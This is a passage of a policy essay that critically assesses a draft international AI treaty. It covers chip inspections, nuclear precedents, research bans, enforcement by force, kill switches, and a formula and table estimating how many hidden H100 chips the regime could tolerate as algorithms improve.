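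The precedent is much weaker evidence that inspections would be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that past treaties show the mechanisms they propose are feasible, not that they would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them. The world has survived these four failures, but if one superintelligence would be as bad as a large nuclear war, as Scher and colleagues believe, an AI treaty would have to prevent every such failure.

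Nuclear negotiators also sometimes left activities out of treaties when they couldn't verify compliance. The 1963 test ban allowed underground tests because they were hard to detect. By contrast, the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16 chips because they consider larger ones too dangerous, even though they accept that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

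Inspectors can also verify the destruction of physical weapons facilities, but they have no equivalent procedure for model weights. They have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that countries declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Objections to global enforcement

The treaty would require a great deal of surveillance. Officials would collect chip sales records and electricity data, interview technicians and track researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues argue that the 16-chip limit would spare nearly all individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and control sensitive exports. They also consider it wrong to monitor consumer computers, which is one reason they want to stop algorithms from improving to the point where such computers become dangerous. Baker and colleagues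 would limit the intrusion further by monitoring only large-scale computing and keeping its contents confidential.

The restrictions on research are harder to defend. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, models would keep improving under any limit on computation. They would permit work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. That line might be hard to draw because a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. They cite American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, though the courts never settled whether those rules violate free speech. They also cite the old export controls on encryption, an awkward precedent because PGP spread abroad anyway.

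The treaty would concentrate power in its Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The council could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members, who could only make recommendations. It would also have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them all the treaty body's data.

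Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it has little force for critics, like the Internet Governance Project, who don't expect such a system.

Some states would refuse to join. The draft offers members access to chips and threatens outsiders with trade restrictions, and Scher and colleagues expect an American-Chinese coalition to attract nearly everyone else. *The Closing Window* is more cautious, arguing that a few hold-outs might be manageable but that large numbers of untracked chips in those countries could defeat the whole regime. A member could also leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, but a government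 leaving to build a superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

The treaty ultimately relies on force. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre, mistaken or not, could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent.

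Scher and colleagues reply that a clear threat of military action makes such action less likely. They describe it as a last resort, and the draft requires an attacker to state its reasons publicly and stop once the danger has passed. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to enforce the rules, but even if they were, attacking a nuclear-armed state would be no safer.

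A less violent option would be to give the United States and China switches that could permanently disable each other's large clusters. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of the draft. The switches would replace the risk of air strikes with the risk that one side would use its switch in an ordinary dispute, or that hackers would gain control of one. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

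### How much evasion the regime could tolerate

Universal control need not mean finding every chip. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, a few hidden chips matter only if someone can use them to train one. The number that authorities could safely miss is roughly

H = F ÷ (r × T)

where F is the computation needed to train a dangerous model, r is what one chip does in a day, and T is how many days a secret run could last before somebody stopped it. The treaty's assumptions put r at about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If F were 10²⁶ and T were a year, H would be about 3,200 H100s. This assumes that one group could use all the chips together efficiently. The same number spread among thousands of unconnected owners would be far less dangerous.

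The safe number shrinks as algorithms improve. The table compares a threefold yearly improvement, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, with a 1.2-fold improvement, an invented figure for what research restrictions might achieve.

| Years after the treaty begins | Safe number of hidden H100s at 3 times a year | At 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,070 | 2,670 |
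| 3 | 119 | 1,850 |
| 5 | 13 | 1,290 |
| 10 | Less than 1 | 520 |

A legal, unregistered cluster would be enough to train a dangerous model after about five years at the faster rate, or about 29 years at the slower rate. The research restrictions are therefore essential to a long halt, but they are among the hardest to verify.

The result depends just as much on F, which nobody knows. Suppose the authorities had to track down the 660,000 smuggled H100s in Epoch AI's central estimate, and one project could gather all the chips they missed. They would have to find more than 99 per cent of the chips if a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, but only just over half if it takes 10²⁸. China would presumably help with the search under the treaty, which would make either target easier to reach.

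This tolerance mostly disappears once somebody trains a dangerous model and its weights leak. The treaty lets anyone keep an unregistered cluster with up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000. An owner could therefore run a stolen model of that size on a cluster that inspectors have no right to monitor.
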